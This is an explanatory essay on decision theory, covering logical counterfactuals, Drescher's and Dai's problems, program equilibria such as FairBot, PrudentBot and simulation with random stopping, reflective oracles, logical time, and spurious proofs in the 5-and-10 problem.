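Several commenters under Drescher's post disagreed with Yudkowsky about Agent X. One argued that the message leaves only mutual cooperation and mutual defection as possible outcomes, so the player facing X should cooperate, regardless of why the choices match. Another said that cooperating against a paper marked "Defect" would make the message false, so the situation would never have come about. On this view, she loses nothing by cooperating, and she gains if X is a copy of her. A critic of this reasoning compared the message to hearing that her answer will match some digit of pi, which wouldn't let her choose the digit.

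Whether she loses anything depends on when the predictor speaks. Suppose he gives the message whenever it would be true and otherwise stays silent, and that she defects if she hears nothing. Let mutual cooperation pay each player $3 and mutual defection $1, while a lone defector gets $4 and a lone cooperator nothing. Her payoffs are:

| What Agent X is | She cooperates if she hears the message | She defects if she hears the message |
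|---|---|---|
| A paper marked "Defect" | $1, after silence | $1 |
| A paper marked "Cooperate" | $3 | $4, after silence |
| An exact copy of her | $3 | $1 |

Being ready to cooperate costs her nothing against a paper marked "Defect", as the commenter claimed, but costs her $1 against one marked "Cooperate". If she doesn't know what X is, she should cooperate on hearing the message only if exact copies are more than half as common as papers marked "Cooperate".

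*Omega's subcontracting to Alpha* (Armstrong 2010) simplifies Drescher's problem and uses a similar message. A friend, Alpha, sends the agent an envelope containing either £1,000,000 or nothing, depending on a coin toss or on whether a distant digit of pi is odd. A perfect predictor then offers her £10 and says that he predicted she would refuse it if and only if the envelope is full. Refusing seems to secure the £1,000,000.

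But the envelope arrives anyway, and her answer doesn't affect its contents. If the predictor appears whenever he can truthfully make this statement, someone who would take the £10 meets him only when her envelope is empty. She averages 0.5 × £1,000,000 + 0.5 × £10 = £500,005. Someone who would refuse meets him only when her envelope is full, and averages £500,000. One commenter compared refusing to selling a dietary supplement to lottery winners and then taking it in the hope of winning the lottery. Others still wanted to refuse, because when the predictor appears, only refusers have the £1,000,000. Yudkowsky would take the £10, but admitted he couldn't say how to compute this answer formally.

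### Learning mathematics by proof and by observation

The physical-cause rule seems to need a distinction between mathematics that the agent works out and mathematics that she learns by looking, but Drescher doubted that such a distinction exists. Suppose the agent runs an automatic theorem prover on a conjecture and reads on the screen that the conjecture is true. She learned this by looking, but she surely ought to be able to use it like any other theorem.

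Drescher then applied the same idea to the boxes. Suppose the predictor simulates the universe from its laws and starting conditions, and establishes that they lead to $1,000,000 in box B. The predictor can tell her this mathematical fact about a computation while her eyes are shut, and she can then infer that exactly one of D and E is true. Drescher added that we can also regard the universe itself as a computer working out what its laws imply, in which case every observation is a result of mathematical reasoning.

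Yudkowsky answered that the rule applies only when what she observes depends partly on the decision she is still making, so she can still learn mathematics from other physical evidence. Mathematical knowledge she gets from something her decision affects has to stay in the causal graph, where changes run only in the direction of the arrows. She can use all other mathematical knowledge freely, including logical inferences, which run in both directions.

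This version handles both of Drescher's examples. The theorem prover's report on an unrelated conjecture isn't downstream of her decision, so she can use it. The predictor's report about the universe is downstream, because simulating the universe includes simulating her. It therefore stays in the graph, even though he presents it as a theorem.

It doesn't answer Drescher's complaint that the rule is circular. To apply the rule, she has to know whether an observation depends on her decision, but the rule was supposed to help define dependence. Yudkowsky's original test can't determine this, because the test relates computations only to other computations, and the observation is physical. He compared the relation to the one between earthquakes and burglar alarms. Each is evidence of the other, but earthquakes set off alarms, not the other way around. He had no experiment that could reveal the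 direction of dependence for logical nodes, and admitted that the rule looked somewhat ad hoc.

A commenter proposed a simpler rule: she may never use a physical fact to infer one logical fact from another. She would first derive everything she can by proof alone, then put the results in her graph and reason causally. Another commenter showed that this rule would make her win less in a game where she picks a number C from 0, 1 and 2. A hidden computation has produced another number E, also 0, 1 or 2. A perfect predictor has forecast her choice as D, and a screen shows F, the remainder when E − D is divided by 3. She wins 1, 10 or 100 units if the remainder when E + C is divided by 3 is 0, 1 or 2, respectively.

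Suppose the screen shows 0, so E equals D and therefore her own choice. If she picks 0, then E is 0 and she should have picked 2. If she picks 2, then E is 2 and she should have picked 0. If she picks 1, then E is 1 and she wins 100, so no other choice would have been better. By the same reasoning, she should pick 2 when the screen shows 1, and 0 when it shows 2. Under this policy, only one display is consistent with each value of E, and she always wins 100. If she isn't allowed to infer anything about E from the screen, she can only guess, and averages 37.

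### Dai's solution

Wei Dai avoided the mistake without deciding how to classify the agent's knowledge. In *Towards a New Decision Theory* (Dai 2009), he describes an agent that has its own source code S and an input made up of its memories and sensory data, and has to choose an output. Under Drescher's post, he wrote the problem with the boxes as a short program that calls S:

1. Set E to 1 if the ith digit of pi is zero, and to 0 otherwise.
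2. Set D to the predictor's forecast of what S returns on the input "box contains $1M", with 1 for one-boxing and 0 for two-boxing.
3. If exactly one of D and E is 1, run S on "box contains $1M" and call the result C. The payoff is 1,001,000 − 1,000C + 1,000,000,000E.
4. Otherwise, run S on "box is empty" and call the result C. The payoff is 1,000 − 1,000C + 1,000,000,000E.

The billion represents the agent's strong wish that the digit be zero. The agent compares policies by their average payoff over the whole program. The average is 100,900,100 if it would one-box on seeing a full box, and 100,101,000 if it would two-box. The wish adds 0.1 × 1,000,000,000 = 100,000,000 to both averages, so the difference of $799,100 comes only from the money.

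The agent may already have received the input "box contains $1M", but it doesn't use this when it compares policies. It therefore never assumes that exactly one of D and E is true, so it doesn't take step 1 of the faulty reasoning.

This answer relies on two assumptions about E. The first is that the agent keeps assigning E a probability of 0.1, even after seeing the full box. This is easy to defend here because the predictor chose i at random. Before he announced i, even someone who knew every digit of pi would have assigned a probability of about 0.1 to the digit being zero, so the calculation needs no special theory of logical uncertainty. The second assumption is that the program computes E without calling S. This makes the digit independent of the agent's policy, but Dai wrote that independence into the program and didn't derive it from a general test.

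Drescher raised a similar concern about D. The program Dai wrote uses the same S for the forecast and the choice, so imagining a different policy changes both. Another program could take the forecast from S₁, a separate function that in fact gives the same answers as S. The agent could then imagine changing S while S₁ stayed the same. In the problem with pi, two-boxing on seeing a full box would then earn $900 more on average if S₁ one-boxes and $100 more if S₁ two-boxes. Both programs give the same result for what the agent actually does, and differ only in what would have happened if it had done something else.

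Dai replied that S is a specific piece of code, and that a real agent would work out which possible programs call that code with its current input. In his examples, he assumes that the predictor has already given the agent good evidence of the program's structure. Another commenter argued that a problem description must be incomplete if it allows two programs with different answers. Drescher disagreed, because the description already covers every physical fact. It leaves out the consequences of choices the agent doesn't make, which he thinks a decision theory should supply.

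## Agents that predict each other

In the problems so far, only one party has needed to predict the other. When two agents each choose by predicting the other, nobody can work out either choice before the other, and a diagram with an arrow for each dependence contains a loop.

The usual test case is a prisoner's dilemma between computer programs. Each player submits a program, and each program reads the other's source code before it chooses. The payoffs are the same as in the game against Agent X: $3 each if both cooperate, $1 each if both defect, and $4 to a lone defector, whose opponent gets nothing.

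### Why mutual simulation never finishes

One natural program simulates its opponent and copies its choice. This works against a program that always defects. But if both players submit it, program 1 runs program 2, which runs program 1, and so on, so neither ever outputs a choice.

Faster computers don't help the agents predict each other, and neither does solving the equations directly. If a and b are the two agents' choices, their programs require a = b and b = a. Mutual cooperation and mutual defection are both fixed points, and the equations don't favour either. In matching pennies, two players each show heads or tails. Player 1 wins if the coins match, and player 2 wins if they differ. If each player correctly predicts the other and responds to win, then a = b and b is the opposite of a, so the equations have no solution.

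The oldest remedy avoids prediction. R. Preston McAfee in 1984 and J. V. Howard in 1988 described a program that cooperates if its opponent's source code is identical to its own and otherwise defects. Two copies cooperate, and neither player can gain by submitting a different program. Moshe Tennenholtz named such a pair a "program equilibrium" in 2004. But adding a comment to one copy makes both programs defect.

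### Cooperation by proof

Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014), in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, replace simulation with proof. Their program FairBot looks for a proof in Peano arithmetic that its opponent will cooperate with it. FairBot cooperates if there is such a proof and defects otherwise.

What FairBot does against itself depends on a theorem that Martin Löb published in 1955. Write □φ for the arithmetical statement that φ has a proof in Peano arithmetic. Löb's theorem is:

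If Peano arithmetic proves □φ → φ, then it proves φ.

If the axioms prove "if φ is provable, then φ is true", they already prove φ. For example, they can prove "if 0 = 1 is provable, then 0 = 1 is true" only if they also prove that 0 = 1. This is surprising because "if φ is provable, then φ is true" sounds harmless for any φ.

The proof uses a self-referential sentence ψ, built by Gödel's method so that the axioms prove ψ equivalent to "□ψ → φ". Assume that they also prove □φ → φ. Then:

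1. If ψ is provable, so is the equivalent statement □ψ → φ.
2. If ψ is provable, then □ψ is provable too, since the axioms can verify any particular proof.
3. Combining these, if ψ is provable, then φ is provable. The axioms can follow this argument, so they prove □ψ → □φ.
4. By the assumption, they therefore prove □ψ → φ.
5. That statement is equivalent to ψ, so they prove ψ, and hence □ψ.
6. Lines 4 and 5 together give φ.

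Now let two versions of FairBot play each other. Let A be "program 1 cooperates" and B be "program 2 cooperates". Peano arithmetic proves each of these lines:

1. □A → B and □B → A, by the definition of FairBot.
2. □(A and B) → (□A and □B), since a proof of both claims yields a proof of each.
3. □(A and B) → (A and B), from lines 1 and 2.
4. A and B, by Löb's theorem.

So the proofs the programs search for exist, and both cooperate. Barasz and colleagues credit this result to Vladimir Slepnev. The result doesn't require identical code, so the two versions can be in different programming languages. They can even use different axioms, provided both sets prove every theorem of some common system strong enough for the argument.

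Mutual defection looked just as consistent, and Barasz and colleagues explain that the symmetry breaks because FairBot needs a proof to cooperate. If the rule is reversed, so that each program defects when it can prove that the other defects and otherwise cooperates, the same four lines prove mutual defection. By Löb's theorem, the programs therefore perform whichever act requires a proof, whether or not it leads to the better outcome.

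FairBot never cooperates with a defector, as long as the axioms prove nothing false about the programs. But it also cooperates with a program that cooperates unconditionally, earning $3 when it could have earned $4 by defecting. Barasz and colleagues therefore designed PrudentBot, which also requires a proof that its opponent would defect against an unconditional defector. PrudentBot cooperates with itself and with FairBot, and defects against the unconditional cooperator.

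For this second proof, PrudentBot needs an additional axiom stating that Peano arithmetic is consistent. FairBot defects against an unconditional defector only because there is no proof that the defector cooperates. If Peano arithmetic were inconsistent, it would prove every statement, including that one, and FairBot would cooperate. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, Peano arithmetic can't prove its own consistency if it is consistent.

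An analyst can diagram cooperation by proof without a causal loop, although Garrabrant sees it as one. The implications in line 1 run from a proof about one program to the other program's act, and any such proof can start from the two source codes. The source codes are therefore common causes of both acts. They meet Pearl's test for a cause, since replacing program 1 with an unconditional defector makes program 2 defect as well. It's much less clear that either act causes the other, because nobody can change program 1's output without changing its code or its opponent.

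### What changes when the search has a limit

No program can decide in general whether a statement has a proof, so FairBot as described isn't a program. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (Critch, 2016) studies a version that searches only for proofs shorter than k characters and defects if it finds none.

Two copies defect if k is too small to complete any relevant proof, but they cooperate once k is large enough. It may seem that they should defect even for a huge k, because each program's cooperation depends on the other's and neither has an instruction to cooperate without proof. Critch had put the question to dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists, and all of them, including Critch, got it wrong at first.

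The proof needs a version of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length. Let p(k) be a statement about the number k, such as "two copies with search limit k cooperate". Suppose the axioms prove that, for every k, if p(k) has a proof of at most f(k) characters, then p(k) is true. If f grows fast enough, the axioms also prove p(k) for every k above some threshold. Proofs about long programs are long, so Critch's general result also allows the search limit to grow with the length of the opponent's code.

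The theorem guarantees that a threshold exists but doesn't give a usable value. Levine says that finding an explicit threshold for a particular proof system is an open problem, and suggests starting with a table of the smallest limits at which simple pairs of programs cooperate. Levine also reports that Duclaux and colleagues have formalised cooperation by proof in Lean 4, a language for machine-checked mathematics, with an automated system that writes the proofs for pairs of programs.

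Critch also points out that a program outputs its choice too late to physically cause the benefit of cooperating, which arises because its opponent has already read its code and predicted its behaviour. An agent who counts only the physical effects of her act would see no reason to cooperate at that point, although submitting a program that cooperates was worthwhile.

### Simulation with a chance of stopping

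The program in *Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2018) still simulates its opponent, but the simulation has a way to end. With a small probability ε, the program cooperates without looking at its opponent. Otherwise, it simulates its opponent playing against it and copies the opponent's action.

When two of these programs play each other, each run has probability ε of being the last in the chain. The average number of runs in a chain is 1/ε, or 10 if ε is 0.1. The last program cooperates, the one that simulated it copies that move, and so on back to the first. Both players therefore cooperate with probability 1, even though each run has only probability ε of cooperating without simulating the other program.

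An opponent who always defects gets $4 with probability ε and $1 otherwise, an average of 1 + 3ε dollars. This is no better than the $3 from cooperating as long as ε is at most 2/3. Cooperating with probability ε guarantees that the program halts, but it also makes the program lose a little to unconditional defectors, averaging $0.90 against them if ε is 0.1.

The instruction for stopping determines which fixed point the programs reach. If the program defected outright with probability ε instead of cooperating, two copies would always defect. Oesterheld compares his program to tit for tat, the strategy for repeated games that starts by cooperating and then copies the opponent's previous move.

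Each simulation is a physical process whose result affects the program that ran it, so the apparent loop is a chain that ends. The real opponent's act isn't part of this chain, because program 1 responds to a simulation of program 2. The simulation resembles the real program 2 because both run the same code.

Players can cooperate without agreeing in advance whether to use simulation or proof. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (Oesterheld, 2022) proves that the simulating program and FairBot cooperate with each other. Let A be "FairBot cooperates" and B be "the simulating program cooperates". FairBot's definition gives □B → A. The simulating program's definition gives A → B, since it cooperates if it stops simulating and otherwise copies FairBot. Together these give □B → B, and B follows by Löb's theorem. PrudentBot also cooperates with the simulating program,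 but only if PrudentBot is modified to accept an opponent that defects against unconditional defectors with probability 1 − ε instead of with certainty.

### What simulating programs can achieve

This method stops working with three players. If every program simulates both of the others with probability 1 − ε, each run starts an average of 2 − 2ε new simulations. For a small ε, the number of simulations tends to grow, and the programs may never finish.

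*Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2025) solves this by giving each program a random "time step", determined by the position of the first number below ε in the program's sequence of random numbers. A program on the first step acts immediately, while one on any later step simulates all the players at earlier steps and responds to the history of their actions. It puts a simulated program on an earlier step by deleting numbers from the start of that program's random sequence. The time steps get smaller at each level of simulation, so the simulations end, and no program can detect whether it is being simulated.

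If the programs also have access to the same random sequence, they can reach any payoffs that meet two conditions: some joint plan could achieve them, and each player gets more than the others could limit her to by acting against her.

Agents that predict each other can reach fewer outcomes without shared randomness. In one example, three pirates have 30 gold pieces and get 10 each if they all cooperate. If one defects while the others cooperate, he gets 14 and they get nothing. A single lawyer can't stop him, but if two pirates each hire a lawyer, all three get 9, whatever the third pirate does.

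Suppose pirate 1 submits a program that defects with probability 3/4, based on a random number that stays the same in every simulation of one run. The other two programs use separate random sequences, so each has at most a 3/4 chance of seeing him defect, independently of the other and of what he really does. If each hires a lawyer whenever it sees a defection, both do so with probability 9/16. His average payoffs are then:

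when he defects: 7/16 × 14 + 9/16 × 9 ≈ 11.19

when he cooperates: 7/16 × 10 + 9/16 × 9 ≈ 9.44

He averages 10.75 gold pieces, more than the 10 he gets by always cooperating. The others could respond by defecting instead of hiring lawyers, but he would still average about 10.66. With shared randomness, they would see the same simulations and could hire their lawyers together, which would limit him to 9.

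Cooper and colleagues prove that this problem extends beyond their own design. Without shared randomness, no programs that learn about each other only by simulation can sustain full cooperation among the pirates, assuming the programs don't threaten to run forever. The problem doesn't arise in games where each player's payoff is a sum of separate contributions from each player's act, because punishments then don't need to coincide.

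Sometimes a program can do better by simulating its opponent more than once. In another example, player 1 can keep $3 or send it to player 2, which doubles it to $6. Player 2 then either returns $4 or keeps everything. Suppose player 2's program keeps everything with probability q, and player 1 sends the money only if one simulation of that program returns $4. Player 2 then averages

(1 − q)(2 + 4q),

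which is $2.25 when q is 1/4, compared with $2 for complete honesty. If player 1 runs two independent simulations and requires both to return $4, player 2's average becomes (1 − q)²(2 + 4q). This is highest when q is 0, so honesty is best. Player 1's program can safely do this because player 2's program doesn't simulate anything.

### An oracle that sometimes answers at random

Random stopping gives matching pennies a solution too, though only in probabilities. Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano (2015), in *Reflective Oracles*, look for such solutions directly, without a chain of simulations. An oracle is an imaginary device that a program can consult. Theirs answers questions of the form "is the probability that machine M outputs 1 greater than p?", where M can consult the same oracle. It must follow these rules:

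- If the probability is above p, it always answers "yes".
- If the probability is below p, it always answers "no".
- If the probability is exactly p, it can give either answer, at random.

The last rule prevents a contradiction when a machine queries whether its probability of outputting 1 is greater than 0.5, then outputs 0 if the answer is "yes" and 1 if it is "no".

| Probability that the oracle answers "yes" | Probability that the machine outputs 1 | Answer the rules require |
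|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | Always "no" |
| 0.7 | 0.3 | Always "no" |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | Either |
| 0 | 1 | Always "yes" |

Only a probability of 0.5 is consistent. If the oracle had to give a definite answer at the critical value, its answers would jump from "no" to "yes", and this machine would have no fixed point. Letting the oracle randomise there provides one, much as continuous trading rules did for self-referential prices in logical induction. Fallenstein and colleagues prove that an oracle exists that follows these rules for every machine certain to finish with an output of 0 or 1.

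They then use it to build causal decision theorists. Suppose an agent has two actions with expected payoffs u₀ and u₁, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. She asks the oracle about a machine that outputs 1 with probability

(u₁ − u₀ + 1) / 2

and whether this is greater than 1/2. She takes action 1 if the answer is "yes" and action 0 if it is "no". The oracle therefore directs her to the better action, and randomises only if the two are equally good.

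In matching pennies, suppose action 1 is "heads" and player 2 shows heads with probability h. Player 1's expected payoffs are h for heads and 1 − h for tails, so the formula gives h. Player 1 always shows heads if h is above 1/2, and never if it's below. Player 2 responds in the opposite way, so the only consistent result is that both show heads half the time. More generally, agents of this kind always play a Nash equilibrium, where no player can gain by changing only their own strategy.

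In the prisoner's dilemma they defect, since each treats the other's act as fixed. This comes from causal decision theory and not from the oracle. Suppose two programs consult a reflective oracle, and each cooperates outright with probability ε and otherwise matches the other's probability of cooperating. Their probabilities a and b satisfy

a = ε + (1 − ε)b and b = ε + (1 − ε)a,

and the only solution is for both to be 1. If ε were 0, any shared probability would fit.

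With ε set to 0.1 for the simulating program, average winnings against three opponents are:

| Program | Against a copy of itself | Against an unconditional defector | Against an unconditional cooperator |
|---|---|---|---|
| FairBot | $3 | $1 | $3 |
| PrudentBot | $3 | $1 | $4 |
| Simulation with random stopping | $3 | $0.90 | $3 |
| Causal agent with a reflective oracle | $1 | $1 | $4 |

Some games have several equilibria, and the rules for the oracle don't determine which one the players reach. In chicken, two drivers head towards each other. If both swerve, they get $3 each. If only one swerves, that driver gets $1 and the other gets $4. If neither swerves, they crash and get nothing. In one equilibrium, driver 1 goes straight and driver 2 swerves. In another, the roles are reversed, and in a third, each driver swerves with probability 1/2. Fallenstein and colleagues show that for any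 equilibrium of a game, some reflective oracle produces it.

The selection is therefore built into the oracle, whose answers are common causes of both players' acts. Nobody could trace these causes step by step, though, because the answers must all be consistent with one another at once. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) reports that some reflective oracles are limit computable, so a program can output guesses that converge on their answers. It also acknowledges that assuming all players use the same oracle is hard to justify. The assumption matters in games such as Chicken, where both drivers go straight and crash if they consult different oracles and each oracle has selected the equilibrium that favours its user.

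### Who decides first?

Another way to remove the loop is to order the two decisions. In the discussion under *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory*, Dai found a case where timeless agents seemed to need such an order. An organiser supplies two timeless AIs and a player submits a third AI. Two of the three, chosen at random, play a prisoner's dilemma that gives 5 each for mutual cooperation, 1 each for mutual defection, and 6 to a lone defector. The organiser's AIs can read the code of the player's AI.

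Suppose the player submits an AI that is a causal decision theorist, which always defects. Each timeless AI is equally likely to face the causal AI or the other timeless AI. Cooperating is worth 0.5 × 5 + 0.5 × 0 = 2.5, and defecting is worth 1, so the timeless AIs cooperate. The causal AI gets 6 whenever it plays, while a timeless AI in its place would get 5. Even a timeless player would therefore submit the causal AI.

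Yudkowsky asked what would happen if the timeless AIs resolved to defect whenever a player submits a causal AI, so that no player has a reason to submit one. Whether this works depends on which responds to the other, the player's choice of AI or the timeless AIs' policy. Yudkowsky considered it an open problem who acts first in such a case.

Dai proposed a logical order of decisions, based on which agent can simulate the other, because the physical order of events doesn't settle who decides first. If Alice can simulate Bob but he can't simulate her, then Bob decides first. He can treat her decision as a response to his, and she has to take his as given.

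Yudkowsky objected that moving second seemed to be a disadvantage. In the game of chicken, a driver who visibly throws her steering wheel out of the window forces the other driver to swerve. If the agent with less computing power always moves first, an agent could gain by using less computing power, but he held that more power or knowledge should never harm a rational agent. He also argued that if both players want to move first, probably neither will, so no fixed logical order can resolve the problem.

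Other commenters gave examples where moving second is better. In war, it helps to know the enemy's plan, and in a negotiation, each side may want the other to name a price first. The clearest case is rock-paper-scissors, where a player who can simulate her opponent always wins. One commenter replied that she could be said to move first by adopting rules such as "rock if you play scissors". But such rules only help if she can predict her opponent's move. If he bases it on a calculation with a googolplex digits of pi, which he can carry out and she can't, she has no way to apply them.

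If both players have exactly the same computing power, each can repeat a scrambling calculation until time is almost up and choose a move based on the result. Neither has time to simulate the other and still act. Their moves are deterministic, but each player's logical uncertainty about the other's move has the same effect as if that move were random.

These examples undermine the claim that everyone wants to move first, but they don't determine who does. In chicken both players want to move first, and in rock-paper-scissors both want to move second. Dai's rule settles the order only when one player can simulate the other but can't be simulated in return.

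### Can logical time run in a circle?

Demski's *Logical Time* develops this idea informally. Suppose a chess player considers moving her bishop, plays out the resulting game in her head, loses, and chooses a different move. Her real move is logically later than the imagined game because it depends on how that game went. An agent who tries to predict something is trying to be logically later than it, so two agents who try to predict each other are competing to be later.

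In a Nash equilibrium, each player seems to be later in logical time than the other, since each responds correctly to what the other does. Demski leaves open whether this is a flaw in game theory or a sign that logical time can contain loops.

He tests the idea by ordering statements by the length of their shortest proofs. An agent that can search through very long proofs is then later than a predictor limited to short ones. But if the predictor uses stronger axioms, which can make some proofs much shorter, it may have a short proof of what the agent will do. By the agent's weaker axioms, the predictor is earlier and the agent can't influence it, yet agents who act as if they controlled the prediction do better. The predictor is later than the agent in the strength of its axioms, even though it is earlier in proof length.

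Logical induction combines these two measures, computing time and strength of axioms, because with enough computing time it learns to predict what stronger axioms would prove. Agents can still predict each other accurately. A logical inductor that has run only briefly can learn to forecast an agent with far more computing power by studying how similar agents behave in similar problems.

Demski answers that such a forecast is always fallible. Any method short of running the later computation has some chance of getting it wrong, and stronger axioms may be inconsistent. The later agent's act therefore always adds some information, even if the forecast is highly reliable. The act can depend on the forecast, which depends on earlier and smaller cases, but the forecast need not depend on the act.

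Cooper and colleagues show that any program that simulates the other players in effect acts at a random time step, and can respond only to deviations at earlier steps. Demski similarly treats every game as a repeated game, because an agent can look at how versions of the players with less time to think would have played it. The agent can then use tit for tat even if the real game happens only once. However, repeated games have a huge range of equilibria, many of them bad for everyone.

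The early forecaster can lose very little accuracy if the later agent has settled into a reliable pattern, but it can be wrong every time if she can read the forecast and wants to defeat it, as player 2 does in matching pennies. Removing the loop also leaves open whether she should treat the forecast as depending on her choice, since the forecaster learned from agents who resemble her but aren't exact copies.

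## Working out what would follow from an action you may not take

A logical counterfactual is a claim about what would be true if a computation had a different result from its actual one. A deterministic agent relies on at least one whenever she compares actions, because her decision procedure outputs only one of them.

The usual tools fail here. In classical logic a false statement implies everything, so "if I two-box, I get a billion dollars" is true of anyone who one-boxes. Conditional probability fails too once the agent is certain what she will do. Demski and Garrabrant point out that the probability of an outcome B given an action A is

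P(B | A) = P(A and B) / P(A),

which is 0/0 for an action she is sure she won't take. Most existing accounts of counterfactuals don't help either, because they deal with possibilities that are at least consistent.

An agent usually doesn't know her choice while she is still deliberating, but she can go wrong with much less self-knowledge than that.

### How an action worth 6 comes to look worth 7

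In Drescher's example, an agent chooses among several numbered actions, each worth its own number. She evaluates action 7 and correctly gets 7. Then she supposes that she chooses action 6. She knows that she always picks the most valuable action and that action 7 is worth 7, so she concludes that if she picks action 6, it must be worth at least 7. Each step follows from what she knows and supposes, but the conclusion is false because action 6 is worth 6.

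LessWrong's wiki entry *5-and-10* gives a version with banknotes. A person who cares only about money supposes that she takes $5 instead of $10, infers that $5 must be the larger amount, and takes the $5.

The agent goes wrong by using the supposed choice to revise her beliefs about what led to it. A timeless agent intervenes on her output, which blocks this inference, so she gets 6. In *Timeless Decision Theory and Meta-Circular Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky adds that the intervention may also be needed to stop an infinite regress, since the formula would otherwise have to model its own output to compute it.

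In the counterfactual, everything that depends on the agent's output still changes, including things she has already seen. Suppose a driver finds the agent dying in the desert and takes her to the city only because he expects her to pay him $100 on arrival. Once in the city, she still calculates that if she didn't pay, he would have left her in the desert, so she pays.

Intervention gives these answers only if the agent already has the right causal graph. Yudkowsky acknowledges that it would be hard to write an algorithm that finds one, since known methods can learn only small causal networks, even without logical nodes. Demski and Garrabrant add that decision problems make this look easier than it is, because the people who set them describe a world with a place left open for the agent and then try different agents there. An agent that is part of the world has to find that place itself,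 which is most of the difficulty.

### A proof that makes itself true

An agent without a causal graph could try to prove what each action leads to. Demski and Garrabrant describe a program that chooses between a $5 note and a $10 note. The rest of the universe is another program, which pays out whatever the agent takes. The agent has both programs' source code and follows these instructions:

1. Search for proofs of statements of the form "if I take $5, I get x, and if I take $10, I get y", where x and y can each be $0, $5 or $10.
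2. If there is such a proof with x greater than y, take $5.
3. If the search ends without one, take $10.

It seems that no such proof should exist. But let P be the statement "if I take $5, I get $5, and if I take $10, I get $0". Then:

1. Suppose that P has a proof the agent can find.
2. The agent then has a proof with x greater than y, so it takes $5.
3. The universe pays $5, so the first half of P is true.
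4. The agent doesn't take $10, so the second half of P is also true, because a false statement implies anything.
5. So if P is provable, P is true. The axioms can follow this argument and prove it.
6. By Löb's theorem, P is therefore provable.

If the search is long enough, the agent finds a proof and takes $5. Demski and Garrabrant call this a spurious proof, although it is valid and P is true. "If I take $10, I get $0" holds only because the agent never takes $10, so it is useless for deciding whether to take $10. Extra thinking time doesn't help, since an agent that gave up early would have taken $10 by default.

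### Changing the search for proofs

The agent above needs a proof to take $5 but not to take $10. An agent that treated both actions alike would act on the first proof it found about what both actions pay. If it tries short proofs first, it takes $10, because a short proof derives the right payoffs directly from the universe's program. But suppose someone rewrites that program to do the same thing in a much more complicated way. That proof gets longer, while the spurious one hardly changes because it doesn't depend on most of the program. The spurious proof is then the shortest, so the agent finds it first.

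Proof length also fails as a definition of what would follow from an action. Garrabrant had informally conjectured a link between the two, and *A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals* answers with a universe where action 1 pays $10 if Peano arithmetic is consistent and $0 if it isn't. Any other action pays $5. Let the agent take action 1 only if Peano arithmetic proves that doing so pays $10. There is then a short proof that action 1 pays nothing:

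1. Suppose the agent takes action 1. Then Peano arithmetic proves that action 1 pays $10.
2. It also proves that the agent takes action 1, since it can check the proof that the agent found.
3. So it proves that the agent gets $10, and therefore that Peano arithmetic is consistent.
4. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, only an inconsistent system can prove this about itself. So Peano arithmetic is inconsistent, and action 1 pays $0.

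Yet Peano arithmetic is consistent, and nothing the agent chooses could change that. Intuitively, action 1 would have paid $10, and the article argues that this is right.

A different repair makes the agent do whatever it can prove it won't do. Garrabrant (2017), in *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory*, calls this the chicken rule. If the axioms prove only truths, they can't prove that an agent with this rule won't take $10, because such a proof would make the agent take it. This blocks the spurious proof of "if I take $10, I get $0". The universe's program lets the agent prove that taking $10 pays $10, so the two proofs together would prove that the agent doesn't take $10.

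A commenter under Garrabrant's post noted that agents with unlimited proof search don't need the chicken rule if they search in order of payoff. Such an agent first looks for an action that provably pays $10, then for one that provably pays $5, and takes the first it finds. It takes the action that the proof is about, so the proven statement can't be true merely because the agent does something else. There may still be a spurious proof that taking $5 pays nothing, but it does no harm.

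These repairs solve the problem of the two notes, but they require the agent to prove what at least one action would yield. In most decisions, an agent can only estimate this from experience.

### Uncertainty and exploration

The problem can remain even for real agents, who are never completely certain what they will do. An AI, for example, may know its own source code but can't know the exact state of its hardware. Demski and Garrabrant argue that an agent who is 95% sure that it faces the problem of the two notes can still make the usual mistake within that 95%.

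Uncertainty prevents division by zero, but the resulting probabilities can still be unsuitable for making decisions. Suppose an agent always takes the left-hand path unless a cosmic ray damages her circuits. Given that she goes right, she is almost certainly damaged, and many other bad things will follow. This forecast is correct, but she is making a mistake if it is her reason for always going left, because the right-hand path may be pleasant for an undamaged agent.

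A better way to learn about an action is to try it. An agent who explores takes each action with some small probability ε and sees what happens. She must not be able to predict when she will explore, or she could treat those occasions as a special case and learn nothing about her ordinary choices. Demski and Garrabrant suggest a rule like the chicken rule, under which she takes a different action if she is too sure which one she will take.

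An action can have different results when it is a rare experiment than when it is a habit. In one example, an applicant for a job as a security guard faces an interviewer who can read her source code. If she steals only as a rare experiment, the interviewer may fail to predict it or may excuse it as a one-off, so she benefits from the experiment. But he won't hire someone who steals routinely.

### Prices for actions that nobody takes

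A logical inductor can estimate payoffs that an agent can't prove. Garrabrant shows that its estimate for an action the agent never takes can also stay wrong forever. In his example, an agent chooses each day between $5 and $10 by comparing the market prices for its expected payoff if it takes each one. Traders set these prices with conditional contracts, which are cancelled if the agent doesn't take the action.

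Suppose one trader starts with most of the money in the market and uses it to hold the expected payoff at about $5 for taking $5 and at about $0 for taking $10. The agent therefore takes $5. The trader's bets on taking $5 were accurate, and its bets on taking $10 are cancelled, so it loses nothing. It can do the same the next day, and no other trader is rich enough to correct the price. The market still counts as a logical inductor, because nobody can make money from a false price on a bet that is always cancelled.

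The error persists because it is pessimistic. If the market overestimated an action's value, the agent would take that action and the trader would lose money. Excessive pessimism can be harmless if it concerns the worse action. Demski and Garrabrant imagine a person who is sure she will take $10 and absurdly believes she would have to be blind to take $5, but who still takes the right note.

In the comments, one reader asked whether the result depends too much on a single rich trader, and suggested funding other traders so that the market always gives each action a minimum probability. Sam Eisenstat replied that this wouldn't cost the rich trader anything, because that trader loses money only if the agent sometimes takes $10, whatever probability the market gives that action. He defended the example as a worst case, since the detailed behaviour of these markets is hard to analyse.

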